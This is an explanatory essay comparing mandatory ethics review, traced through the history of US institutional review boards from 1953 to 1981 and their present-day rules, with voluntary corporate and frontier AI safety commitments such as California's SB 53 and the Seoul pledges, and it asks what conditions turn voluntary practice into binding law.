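# Mandatory review boards or voluntary commitments as paths for AI safety oversight

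## What mandatory review and voluntary commitments are

Mandatory review and voluntary commitments are two ways of overseeing work that could harm people who have no say in whether it is done. Under mandatory review, a law or a funder requires anyone who wants to do the work to first get approval from a committee or an official. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law or contract requires it to keep.

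In the United States, medical researchers and large companies both faced demands for outside oversight during the second half of the twentieth century, with different results. Research on human subjects came under mandatory advance review, a requirement Congress first wrote into statute in the National Research Act of 1974. Companies' efforts for workers, neighbours and the environment beyond their legal duties were mostly governed by voluntary pledges and codes, with a few exceptions that became law or enforceable contract. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now have a mix of voluntary and legally enforceable commitments. They have made safety pledges to several governments, and a California statute enacted in September 2025 lets the state seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own safety policy. The reasons research ethics and corporate responsibility developed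 differently bear on what to expect for AI.

### The basic terms

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts and can require changes or stop it. For trials of drugs, medical devices and similar products, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) requires at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are outside science and at least one with no other tie to the institution. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. Some reviews are required only by a university's own policy, because many universities send all their human-subjects research to the same board, including studies that no federal rule covers.

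Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what companies undertake for workers, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. Examples include a clothing brand's code of conduct for its supplier factories and a manufacturer's promise to cut emissions further than its permit requires. Much of CSR is self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes and polices its own rules. Codification turns such a voluntary practice into a binding rule that a court, regulator, funder or arbitrator can enforce with a penalty.

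A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The boundary is hard to draw because the frontier moves. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a fixed threshold, covering developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It classes a developer as "large" if the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies can work out in advance whether they meet these tests, but the thresholds can become outdated, so the statute requires a state department to reassess the definitions every year. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) instead use a relative definition, covering models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.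 The pledges that seven companies gave the White House in July 2023 had a narrower scope. As Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, those pledges defined frontier models as more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which excluded everything already on the market.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Most of these policies rely on thresholds. For example, a developer might name a level of skill at helping a novice make a biological weapon, describe the tests that would show a model had reached it, and list the safeguards required before anyone outside the company can use such a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first such policies to September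 2023 and lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number more than doubled in 2025.

### Four questions behind "mandatory or voluntary"

Mandatory schemes can differ widely in what they require. The federal rules on drug trials prohibit a trial from starting until a board has approved it. The California statute requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. But nobody has to approve the model, and the developer chooses the thresholds itself. A developer can therefore comply with the core of the statute by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

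It helps to ask separately who writes the rule, who checks compliance, whether approval comes before or after the act, and what the consequences of a breach are. A legislature, an agency, a trade association, the parties to a contract or the company itself may write the rule, and whoever writes it also decides what it leaves out. The checker may be a state inspector or an auditor whom the company picks and pays.

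The timing of oversight matters most where harm is hard to undo. Requiring approval beforehand can stop a dangerous trial before anyone gets hurt, but it also delays harmless ones. Penalties afterwards don't interfere with harmless work, but they come too late for the first victims. Prior approval usually needs some exceptions. The drug rules, for instance, let a doctor use an experimental treatment in a life-threatening emergency without the board's approval, as long as the board gets a report within five working days.

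The size of a fine can be a poor guide to how much a breach would hurt a company. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that the statute treats as large. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rules on drug trials, can refuse to consider data from a trial that no board approved. Drug makers run trials to submit those data to the FDA, so a breach can make the trial worthless.

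Five schemes show the range. The FDA's rules are the example of a law, and they bind even a company that funds its trial entirely with its own money. A funding condition binds only those who accept a government grant or contract. The closest example among the five is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), or Common Rule, which relies on the same kind of board but applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or support. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), agencies may not spend federal money on human-subjects research that fails to meet the policy, and an agency head can cut off a project midway. A company that runs a psychology experiment with its own money generally doesn't need a board's approval.

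The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh is an enforceable contract that clothing brands and trade unions signed in 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. Signing was voluntary, but a brand that signed and then broke the terms could face arbitration. Responsible Care, the safety programme of the American chemical industry's trade association, is an audited industry code whose members must have outside auditors certify their management systems. The commitments that sixteen AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are a bare pledge.

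| Scheme | Who writes the rule | Who checks | When approval comes | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules on trials (law) | A federal agency, under a statute | The institution's board; the FDA inspects the board | Before the trial starts | A halt to new studies, disqualification of the board or institution, refusal of the data |
| Common Rule (funding condition) | Federal agencies | The institution's board; agencies can inspect its records | Before the research starts | Loss of federal money |
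| Bangladesh Accord (contract) | Brands and unions, by negotiation | Independent inspectors | No prior approval; inspection of working factories | An arbitration award that a court can enforce |
| Responsible Care (audited code) | The trade association | Outside auditors | No prior approval; periodic audits | At worst, expulsion from the association |
| Seoul commitments (bare pledge) | Each company sets its own thresholds within a common text | The company, and outsiders if it invites them | Before release, by the company's own decision | Reputation |

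In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it at all if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. That is close to what an IRB does, except that the company judges its own case and faces no penalty for ignoring the result. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same gap. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The six signatories later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This changed who checks but added no legal penalty for a breach.

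Research review is also a mixture, a mandatory system with a good deal of self-regulation inside it. The government writes the rule and can inspect the board, but the board that decides often belongs to the institution that wants to do the research, and all but one of its members may work there. The Bangladesh contract mixes the two differently, since brands could choose whether to sign it but were bound by it once they did.

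Separating these questions also clarifies complaints about AI companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company assessments from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A company or a legislature could fix any one of these problems without fixing the others. For example, an independent audit against a vague threshold may still establish very little.

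### Six candidate conditions for codification

The histories of research ethics and corporate responsibility suggest six conditions that may help turn a voluntary practice into a binding rule. These are hypotheses, and the cases may provide evidence against any of them.

1. A scandal with identifiable victims. Legislators find it easier to act for people with names and injuries than against a risk that exists only as a probability.
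2. A lever the government already holds, such as a research grant or the power to keep a drug off the market. Attaching a new requirement to it takes less political effort than building an agency from nothing.
3. An existing practice that law can copy. Lawmakers then need not invent a procedure, and opponents have trouble arguing that nobody could follow it.
4. An interest of the regulated in being regulated. A common rule can protect careful companies from cheaper, careless rivals, or restore public trust in a whole field.
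5. Weak or divided opposition within one jurisdiction. A rule has better prospects where its opponents cannot combine to block it or credibly threaten to move elsewhere.
6. Conduct that outsiders can check. A court or regulator can penalise only what someone is able to observe and prove.

Some of these, most obviously existing practice, could either lead to a law or make one seem unnecessary. The California legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting across the industry was not consistent enough to protect the public. It modeled the law on that practice and passed it to address the gaps. A legislature could just as well decide that a tolerable voluntary practice needs no law. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 White House pledges would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.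 OpenAI takes the more hopeful view in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which counts the pledges among the building blocks that already exist.

OpenAI's blueprint also bears on whether regulated companies have an interest in binding rules. As Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published it in June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and proposed that federal law codify recent and pending state laws. It is hard to tell from outside why a company would make such a proposal. It may want a rule because it already complies and its rivals do not. It may also prefer one mild federal rule to several strict state ones, especially if the federal rule preempts, or overrides, state law. The hypothesis is only that such an interest makes a binding rule more likely, not that the rule would be good.

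How well outsiders can check compliance depends on their access. A factory inspector can see a locked fire exit, but an outsider checking whether an AI model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability needs access to the model, suitable tests and some agreement on how to read the results. The Seoul text includes the principle that it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds "have been breached", but it leaves each company to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in the assessment.

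A few cases are not enough to show how much each condition matters, especially since several of the conditions often occur together. A condition may also be present before a binding rule without having helped cause it. Cases where the condition was present but no rule followed, or where a rule came without it, are more informative. Scandals need special care because people best remember the ones that led to laws. Corporate histories help correct for this. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the collapse of Rana Plaza in 2013 each killed more than a thousand people, and companies responded to Bhopal with an industry code and to Rana Plaza with a contract that an arbitrator could enforce.

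## How US research ethics review became law, 1953–1981

Ethics review of medical research in the United States began in 1953 as a rule that one government hospital made for its own staff. By 1981 it was a condition of federal research money and a legal requirement for drug trials. The review committees themselves changed fairly little over those years, while the rules about who needed review and the consequences of skipping it changed more.

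In the early 1950s no federal or state statute dealt specifically with experiments on people. The relevant law came from malpractice suits, mostly against doctors who had tried something unusual on a patient. Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, traced the later rules through government files and interviews with the officials behind them. He found that the courts had tended to equate experimenting with carelessness. In 1935 a Michigan court accepted that medicine needed some experimentation to progress, as long as the patient consented and the doctor did not stray too far from accepted methods. The ruling did not settle what a researcher owed to someone who stood to gain nothing from the experiment.

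### A house rule at the National Institutes of Health

In July 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, opened a research hospital, the Clinical Center, in Bethesda, Maryland. The NIH was then part of the Public Health Service (PHS), within the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the forerunner of today's Department of Health and Human Services. Besides patients, the hospital housed healthy people as a comparison group. The first were members of the Brethren and Mennonite churches who objected to fighting in the Korean War. As Rubenstein (2012) reports in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*, they did their national service by living in the hospital and taking part in experiments.

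Healthy volunteers posed a new problem, since none had come to the hospital for treatment. Under rules the NIH issued in November 1953, every project on healthy volunteers went to a Clinical Research Committee set up by the hospital's medical board. A project on patients went there only if someone referred it as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice. The NIH's director made the final decision. Researchers had to explain the study to all their subjects, but they needed written consent only if the study might be unusually hazardous.

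Officials thought it intrusive for a committee to come between a patient and a doctor, so patients in research got less protection than healthy volunteers. In *Report on Charge III*, a 1973 review for the government, Katz, Brown and colleagues wrote that a committee had approved all human research at the NIH Clinical Center in advance since 1953. But James Shannon, who directed the NIH from 1955 to 1968, told Frankel that the institutes had used nonstandard procedures on patients without the careful review that a healthy volunteer would have received.

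These rules bound only the NIH's own researchers, who had to follow them as employees. Scientists at universities and hospitals who held NIH grants had no such duty. Expert panels judged whether their proposals were good science and served the NIH's mission, but the panels did not have to apply any particular ethical standard. Once funded, a grantee could work for up to seven years under whatever rules the home institution had.

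Few institutions had written procedures for clinical research in the early 1960s. In 1960 the NIH paid the Law-Medicine Research Institute at Boston University to find out what researchers did in practice. The institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine in 1962, and 52 replied. Nine had a written procedure, and only two of those procedures applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms. The NIH's internal rule was by then almost ten years old, and there was little sign that other institutions were copying it voluntarily.

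### Why the international codes did not bind American researchers

A well-known code of research ethics had existed since 1947, when an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The tribunal's judgment set out ten principles for research on people, the first of which was that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The manuals used to train researchers in ethics review trace American research ethics to this Nuremberg Code. The sociologist Laura Stark told Rubenstein that this had puzzled her, because historians were meanwhile explaining why the code had so little effect on American medicine.

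One reason is that the code had no means of enforcement. It made investigators solely responsible for obtaining consent and for deciding whether their own work was ethical, as the National Academies' *The Regulatory Framework for Protecting Humans in Research* points out. Some researchers also took it to cover only healthy subjects, which excluded most of their work. Katz and colleagues thought the cruelty of the camp experiments had made it harder for doctors to see that ordinary research raised similar problems on a smaller scale.

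In the late 1950s the NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code or something like it, but the attempt failed, largely because officials could not devise a single text that suited every kind of biomedical experiment. The US Army did write the code into its research contracts, which suggests that the NIH could have made it binding too. Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia who later became famous for exposing unethical research, protested against the Army's clause in 1961, according to *Beecher Reconsidered* (2019).

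The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, was similarly weak because the association could advise doctors but had no authority over American laboratories. The guidelines that the American Medical Association issued two years later did not include the declaration's right for subjects to withdraw at any time. They did allow research on children only where competent adults would not be suitable subjects, a limit the declaration lacked. No one was responsible for reconciling the two documents. Katz and colleagues described such codes as "unelaborated tablets of exhortation" and saw their growing number as a tacit admission that the professions could not rely on investigators to police themselves.

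Congress passed one binding rule in this period. Its 1962 amendments to the drug laws required investigators to get consent, with some exemptions, from people on whom they tested experimental drugs. Beecher and other prominent scientists had warned that a consent requirement would "cripple" American medical research. The amendments gave the FDA authority over drug testing regardless of who paid for it, but they did not require review by a committee.

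### The cancer-cell case and the resolution of 1965

In July 1963 doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, and Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine, ran the study. The doctors told the patients that the procedure was experimental, but not that the cells were cancerous. Many of the patients were incapacitated or spoke no English. Newspapers began to report the study in early 1964. New York State's disciplinary authorities later found Southam and Mandel guilty of fraud or deceit and of unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation for a year.

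The PHS had helped pay for the study. When the case led to a lawsuit, the hospital demanded that the PHS take over its defence, but the PHS refused and denied any legal responsibility. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on whether a funder could be liable for what its grantees did.

Shannon already had doubts about leaving grantees unsupervised. A surgeon at a university hospital had transplanted an animal's kidney into a person without consulting anyone, though the operation then had no real prospect of helping the patient or adding to knowledge. In early 1964 Shannon asked Robert Livingston, an NIH official, to study the problem. That November, Livingston's report advised against NIH standards, arguing that they would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" clinical research and that a body outside the government should write any code. Shannon called this part of the report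 "wholly unsatisfactory". He didn't want the NIH to write a detailed code either, but he thought it had to ensure that every institution had some way of reviewing its experiments.

Grant money was first used for this purpose at a single NIH institute. In March 1965 the National Heart Institute began requiring any institution that proposed hazardous research to submit a statement accepting responsibility for the procedure, and it could withhold the grant until the statement arrived. In July an NIH committee adopted the basic principles of this requirement for the other institutes as a stopgap.

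Shannon and the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, then took the wider question to the National Advisory Health Council, a group of outside medical and scientific advisers. At the council's September 1965 meeting, one participant warned that the PHS would "look pretty bad" in court if it had no way of even knowing about problems like the one in Brooklyn. On 3 December the council resolved that the PHS should support research on human beings only if colleagues at the investigator's institution had reviewed it first.

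The resolution was advisory, but it gave officials political cover. Shannon later said it was much better for professionals outside the government to announce restrictions on themselves than for federal bureaucrats to announce them.

### What the 1966 policy required

William Stewart, Terry's successor as Surgeon General, turned the advice into a condition of funding on 8 February 1966. To get a new or renewed PHS grant for clinical research on people, an institution had to explain in its application how a committee of the investigator's associates would review the work in advance. The committee had to make an independent judgment about the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

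A revised version followed on 1 July (text in Stewart, 1966, *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*). It extended the policy to PHS grants for training and demonstration projects, and covered all investigations involving human subjects. Committee members could have no vested interest in the project, and the committee as a whole needed more than scientific expertise. The institution had to monitor projects after approval and keep written records of the committee's decisions and of subjects' consent. In December Stewart confirmed that the policy covered the social and behavioural sciences. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher had complained the year before about federally funded personality tests that asked people about their sex lives and religious views.

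The July version also required each institution to file one general "assurance" instead of describing its review arrangements in every application. This signed document committed the institution to the policy and described its committee and procedures. After 1 November 1966, the PHS would not consider an application for research on human subjects from an institution without an approved assurance.

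The PHS could enforce this requirement easily because institutions had to show their review arrangements before they received money. It did not need to catch violations, go to court or send inspectors. A university that refused would have shut all its researchers out of PHS grants for human research, so careful researchers had a reason to press their colleagues to accept review. Large sums were at stake. In 1970 the NIH alone provided about 53 per cent of federal support for medical research and made more than 11,000 research grants, slightly over 30 per cent of which involved human subjects.

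The policy was much weaker on substance. It did not define informed consent or set a limit on acceptable risk. Stewart told university administrators that their own "wisdom and sound professional judgment" would settle such matters. The policy also did not require any reviewer from outside the institution, and it had no legal force over research that the PHS did not fund.

Many committees reviewed more research than they had to. NIH officials had hoped that an institution with a committee would use it for all its human research, and this largely happened. The sociologist Bernard Barber and his colleagues later estimated that 85 per cent of the committees they surveyed reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, whoever paid for it. Committee review had barely spread in the decade before 1962, when it was voluntary, but once grants depended on having a committee, institutions chose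 to extend its work beyond what was required.

Shannon remembered little opposition. Some behavioural scientists objected that their experiments depended on deceiving subjects, and some investigators disliked the extra paperwork. Institutions won one concession in early 1967, when the PHS stopped requiring them to certify on each application that the committee had reviewed or would review the project. The PHS restored the requirement in 1969 because officials wanted proof that an institution had noticed when a project involved human subjects.

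### Beecher's article and the role of scandal

Many histories give Beecher much of the credit for these reforms. His "Ethics and Clinical Research," published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966, briefly described 22 studies that had put people at risk without properly informing them. In one, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and 25 of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, researchers fed live hepatitis virus to residents of a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The Brooklyn cancer study was example 17. Beecher had also looked through 100 consecutive studies from 1964 in what he called an excellent journal, and 12 seemed unethical to him.

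Beecher had tipped off the *New York Times*, *Time* and other publications beforehand, and their coverage led legislators to ask the NIH what it planned to do. David Rothman's history *Strangers at the Bedside* starts from this episode: "Change began with a whistle-blower and a scandal." Rothman argues that Beecher's indictment helped inspire the movement that brought new rules and new people into medical decisions.

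Beecher's article came out four months after Stewart's first policy, so it cannot have caused that policy. But he had made similar charges in a talk the year before. According to the American College of Surgeons (2022), two colleagues held a press conference the day after the talk to accuse him of gross exaggeration, and the dispute drew national publicity. The talk may therefore have added to the pressure on the NIH while it was deciding what to do. Frankel, who finished his study before the Tuskegee scandal broke, concluded that the momentum inside the PHS was already strong when the article appeared.

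Beecher was also an unlikely founder of a regulatory system. *Beecher's Bombshell*, in which the research ethics association PRIM&R summarizes an article by Stark, describes him as an elitist who wanted to preserve professional discretion. He hoped to change researchers' priorities without putting them under new rules.

### Stark's argument: review as protection for the NIH

Stark gives more weight to the NIH's lawyers. In *Victims in Our Own Minds* (2007), which draws on NIH archives, she argues that the department's leaders wanted to avoid financial responsibility for the fast-growing number of researchers they funded. Terry had maintained that grantees were unlikely to behave unethically because they had already passed scientific peer review. The lawyers disagreed. In July 1965, one complained about Terry's "glowing assurance" of grantees' integrity and warned that too much could go wrong.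 Stewart was more willing to follow the lawyers' plan to make each researcher's own institution responsible for protecting its subjects. In Stark's reading, the 1966 memos set up local committees in order to shift responsibility away from the NIH.

Her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) describes two more advantages of group review for the NIH and its scientists. Researchers could keep much of their traditional discretion, because a committee of colleagues could judge each project without a fixed code. They could also avoid consent documents, which NIH researchers had resisted even after the 1962 drug amendments.

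The two explanations overlap in the Brooklyn case, which was both a public scandal and a legal threat to the PHS. Frankel's account supports Stark on the officials' fear of liability, and the council's discussion of how the PHS would look in court is hard to explain otherwise. Frankel's account gives less support to the idea that liability was the main motive. Shannon told the council that keeping the government out of trouble was a "minor" responsibility, and that the major one was to encourage sound research. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the lawyers weren't concerned only with money either. Stark quotes one who insisted, against investigators who thought they knew best, that people had a right to refuse to take part in research for any reason or none.

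Stark's argument is strongest as an explanation of why review took the form of local committees. A scandal could show that something had to change, but not that the change should be a committee at each university instead of an NIH code or a national board. The lawyers' advice favored local committees, and officials had other reasons to choose them. They thought that federal staff could not supervise tens of thousands of grants and contracts, that one set of detailed rules would not fit such varied research, and that a grant should leave a scientist as free as possible. It is less certain that the arrangement protected the NIH. The NIH had already denied responsibility in the Brooklyn case without any such policy, and a funder that approves an institution's safeguards might find it harder to deny involvement in them.

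### The Yellow Book

In April 1971 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare extended the PHS system to all its grants and contracts that might put human subjects at risk, including those for education and social services. That December it published a guide to the policy, which became known as the "Yellow Book" (U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1971). The guide set out what informed consent had to include and how to document it, and stated that an institution's officials could not reverse a committee's refusal.

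The guide listed two penalties. The department's secretary could end a grant or contract if the institution had seriously failed to comply. The secretary could also question whether an institution should remain eligible for future funds if it failed to protect people in its care, "whether or not DHEW funds are involved". The second penalty, in principle, let the department use its grants to influence research it did not pay for. But two years later, Katz and colleagues concluded that no one had devised effective procedures for enforcing the policy when institutions disregarded it.

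The FDA issued similar rules for tests of experimental drugs in 1971. By 1973 more than 700 American research institutions had set up review committees to satisfy the department or the PHS.

### Tuskegee

None of this had stopped a study the PHS had been running since 1932. In Macon County, Alabama, its doctors followed hundreds of poor Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed without treatment. They misled the men into believing they were being treated, and continued the study after penicillin had become the standard remedy. The men got free meals, transport and some unrelated medical care, and later $50 towards their burial. Researchers had published the study's findings in medical journals over the years, as *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes, but it became a national scandal only in July 1972, when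 newspapers reported it.

The grant policy could not apply to the Tuskegee study, because PHS staff ran it and there was no grantee from whom to withhold money. A separate 1967 policy required committees to review the PHS's own research in advance, but it did not require continuing review and left it to investigators to report significant changes.

The department appointed a panel to investigate and to judge, among other things, whether existing protections were good enough. In *Report on Charge III*, published in 1973, Katz and colleagues called the local committees an important advance and wanted to keep review before research began. But they thought the rules were too vague to be of much use, and tested them on the Tuskegee study. A committee reviewing that study under the current guidelines would have found no guidance on when to tell the men about penicillin, or on whether poor and uneducated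 men were suitable subjects at all. Because committees did not publish their decisions, each had to work out its own answers to the same questions.

The panel's main proposal was that Congress create a permanent National Human Investigation Board outside the department. The panel did not believe that an agency that carried out and funded so much research could regulate it dispassionately. The board would have had authority over at least all federally supported research on human subjects, including the military's, and ideally over private research too. It would have written detailed rules, heard appeals from investigators and published important decisions so that precedent could build up as in the common law. The panel also wanted insurance that would compensate injured subjects without proof of fault, and a group at each institution to advise people deciding whether to take part.

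### Why Congress chose local boards

Two senators had already introduced competing bills in 1972. Jacob Javits proposed to write most of the department's existing requirements into law. Hubert Humphrey wanted an independent federal board that could set guidelines, review research and stop studies. According to the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, the medical establishment vigorously opposed regulation, and Humphrey's bill failed.

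Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on human experimentation in 1973, which led to an agreement that the department would issue its own regulations. The NIH and the FDA were under threat of litigation and strongly preferred their own rules to an independent body, according to CSPO's *Health Research Policy*, a timeline from a science policy centre at Arizona State University. The department issued its regulations on 30 May 1974, six weeks before the new statute took effect.

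President Nixon signed the *National Research Act* into law on 12 July 1974. The House had passed its first version by 354 votes to 9 in May 1973, and the Senate had followed by 81 to 6 that September. The Senate approved the final text by 72 to 14 on 27 June 1974, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 865*, and the House by 311 to 10 the next day. These margins don't cleanly measure support for ethics review, because the bill also created a programme of research training awards, which many members had reason to want anyway.

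The act required the department to mandate a review board at any institution that applied for PHS money to study human subjects. This gave the existing grant condition a firmer legal basis, because only Congress could repeal the act, while a Surgeon General could have withdrawn the 1966 policy with a memo. The act did not extend the requirement to companies and laboratories that took no federal money.

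Instead of a national board, Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which dealt with both biomedical and behavioural research. It had 11 members and could only give advice. The original proposal was for a permanent body, but legislators compromised on a term of less than three years, according to a Hastings Center essay on the act's fiftieth anniversary.

Local boards were an easy compromise. Hundreds of institutions already had them, so Congress could respond to Tuskegee without creating a new agency or asking most universities to do anything unfamiliar. Committees of colleagues would still review researchers' work, and the department would keep control of the rules. Riley (2013) describes the result as "audited self-regulation", very different from the command-and-control approach of other federal regulation of the period.

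Scandal played a clearer role in 1974 than in 1966. Javits and Humphrey both introduced their bills in response to Tuskegee, and the hearings followed within a year of the study's exposure. But the scandal did not determine the law's contents. The panel that studied Tuskegee most closely asked for a strong national regulator. Congress instead enacted a system that the NIH had designed eight years earlier, before most Americans had heard of the study.

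### The Belmont Report and the 1981 regulations

The act also directed the commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The commission set out three in the Belmont Report of 1979, which linked each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks of a study against its likely benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, so that the burdens of research do not fall on people merely because they are poor or easy to recruit.

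The Belmont Report had no legal force of its own. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects could send recommendations to the department's secretary about research that the department conducted, supported or regulated. Its recommendations about any other research went to Congress, as the commission explained in its report on review boards (1978).

The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, and the FDA revised their regulations in 1981 in response to the commission's work. The department's rules remained a condition of its funding, while the FDA's also covered privately funded trials. The National Academies note that the new text focused on obtaining and documenting consent and gave little guidance on assessing risks and benefits or selecting subjects. The Tuskegee panel had found the old rules too vague on these points, among others.

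Other federal agencies still had their own policies or none. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended that they all adopt the department's regulations. Ten years later, 15 departments and agencies did so by publishing the Common Rule, but it did not create a common body to interpret the requirements. In 2001 another federal advisory commission found that agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. The national board proposed in 1973 would have had the authority to settle those differences.

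## How review boards work and what is known of their effect

Two similar sets of federal rules govern review boards: the Common Rule for federally supported research and the FDA's rules for trials of the products it regulates. In 2016 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to make them consistent where it could. The FDA proposed a rule for this in 2022 but had not finalized it by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 2,300 active boards in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), and 58 per cent of them reviewed both federally supported research and trials of FDA-regulated products.

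### What the rules require

The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information or tissue the researcher uses. Removing the names from a set of medical records can therefore take a study outside the Common Rule.

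The amount of review depends on the risk. Some studies are exempt, such as anonymous surveys and comparisons of ordinary teaching methods. A study may qualify for expedited review if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine check-up. The chair or another experienced member can then approve it alone, but only the full board can reject it. Riskier studies go to a board meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The board must also include someone with no tie to the institution, but that member doesn't have to attend.

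To approve a study, the board must find that:

- the design keeps risks as low as it can, for instance by using tests that patients need anyway;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge (the board must disregard the long-range effects of applying that knowledge);
- the researchers will choose subjects fairly, with extra safeguards for people who are easy to pressure;
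- they will obtain and document informed consent, unless the board has grounds to waive it;
- the plan protects subjects' privacy and, where appropriate, monitors incoming data for signs of harm.

A board keeps its authority over a study after approving it. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year. The Common Rule has dropped this requirement for most low-risk studies, but the FDA has kept it. The board can send someone to watch researchers obtain consent. It can suspend or end a study if the researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, and it must report its reasons to the institution and the government.

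Institutions that do federally supported research must also file an assurance, much as PHS grantees had to from 1966. Most file it with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the research the department conducts or pays for. If OHRP suspends the assurance, the institution can't continue that research. A company that runs only FDA-regulated trials doesn't need an assurance.

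### An invented trial, from submission to approval

Suppose a company has developed a pill to prevent migraine and wants to test it on 120 adults at a university hospital. An NIH grant pays for part of the work, so both sets of rules apply. The company has filed the application that the FDA requires before anyone tests a new drug on people.

The doctor in charge sends the board a consent form and a protocol, the detailed plan of the study. Because the drug is experimental, the board's staff schedule the study for a full meeting. One board member is a paid consultant to the company, so she may answer the board's questions about the drug but may not otherwise take part in the review.

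At the meeting, the members find four problems. The protocol calls for a new brain scan with an injected dye, although most patients will already have a recent scan that would do. The doctor plans to recruit mainly from the clinic's junior staff, who may find it hard to say no. The consent form leaves out the liver inflammation that a few people developed in an earlier trial. It also releases the company from liability for negligence, which federal rules forbid.

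The board requires the doctor to use existing scans where possible, recruit patients instead of staff, explain the liver risk near the top of the form and delete the release. It also asks for a blood test every two weeks. The doctor replies that monthly tests would catch the problem just as well, and the board agrees after reading the earlier trial's results. It approves the revised protocol. The doctor may enrol the first patient only after the university certifies the approval to the NIH.

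If the doctor later wants to double the dose, the board has to approve that too. Only changes needed to remove an immediate hazard can go ahead without its approval.

Together, these changes make the trial safer and more honest without stopping it. But they depend heavily on what the doctor chose to send the board. If the doctor had left out the earlier liver cases, the board might never have known to ask about them.

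### Research that no federal rule covers

Privately funded research that does not test an FDA-regulated product, such as a trial of a new surgical technique, falls outside both sets of rules, though state law may still require review.

Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO investigators had tested the review system undercover by inventing a review board. The board had a website, a mailbox and no medical expertise, and it advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The fake board could have done so without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was private and involved no FDA-regulated product. The investigators turned the company down and destroyed its documents.

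Data research raises a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the Common Rule sufficiently protects people whose identifiable records developers use to build AI applications. It also reports concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

### How boards judge the same study

The GAO team also invented a medical device company and a post-surgical healing device for women, with fake specifications. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The team sent the protocol to three real, independent boards, meaning boards with no tie to an institution that conducts or sponsors research.

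In a test of three review boards, one unanimously approved a study of a device after minor edits. The board described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe" and hadn't checked the company's false claim that the FDA had cleared it. An employee of another board called the protocol "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". ProPublica identified the approving board as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast stopped taking on FDA-regulated studies after the test and later closed.

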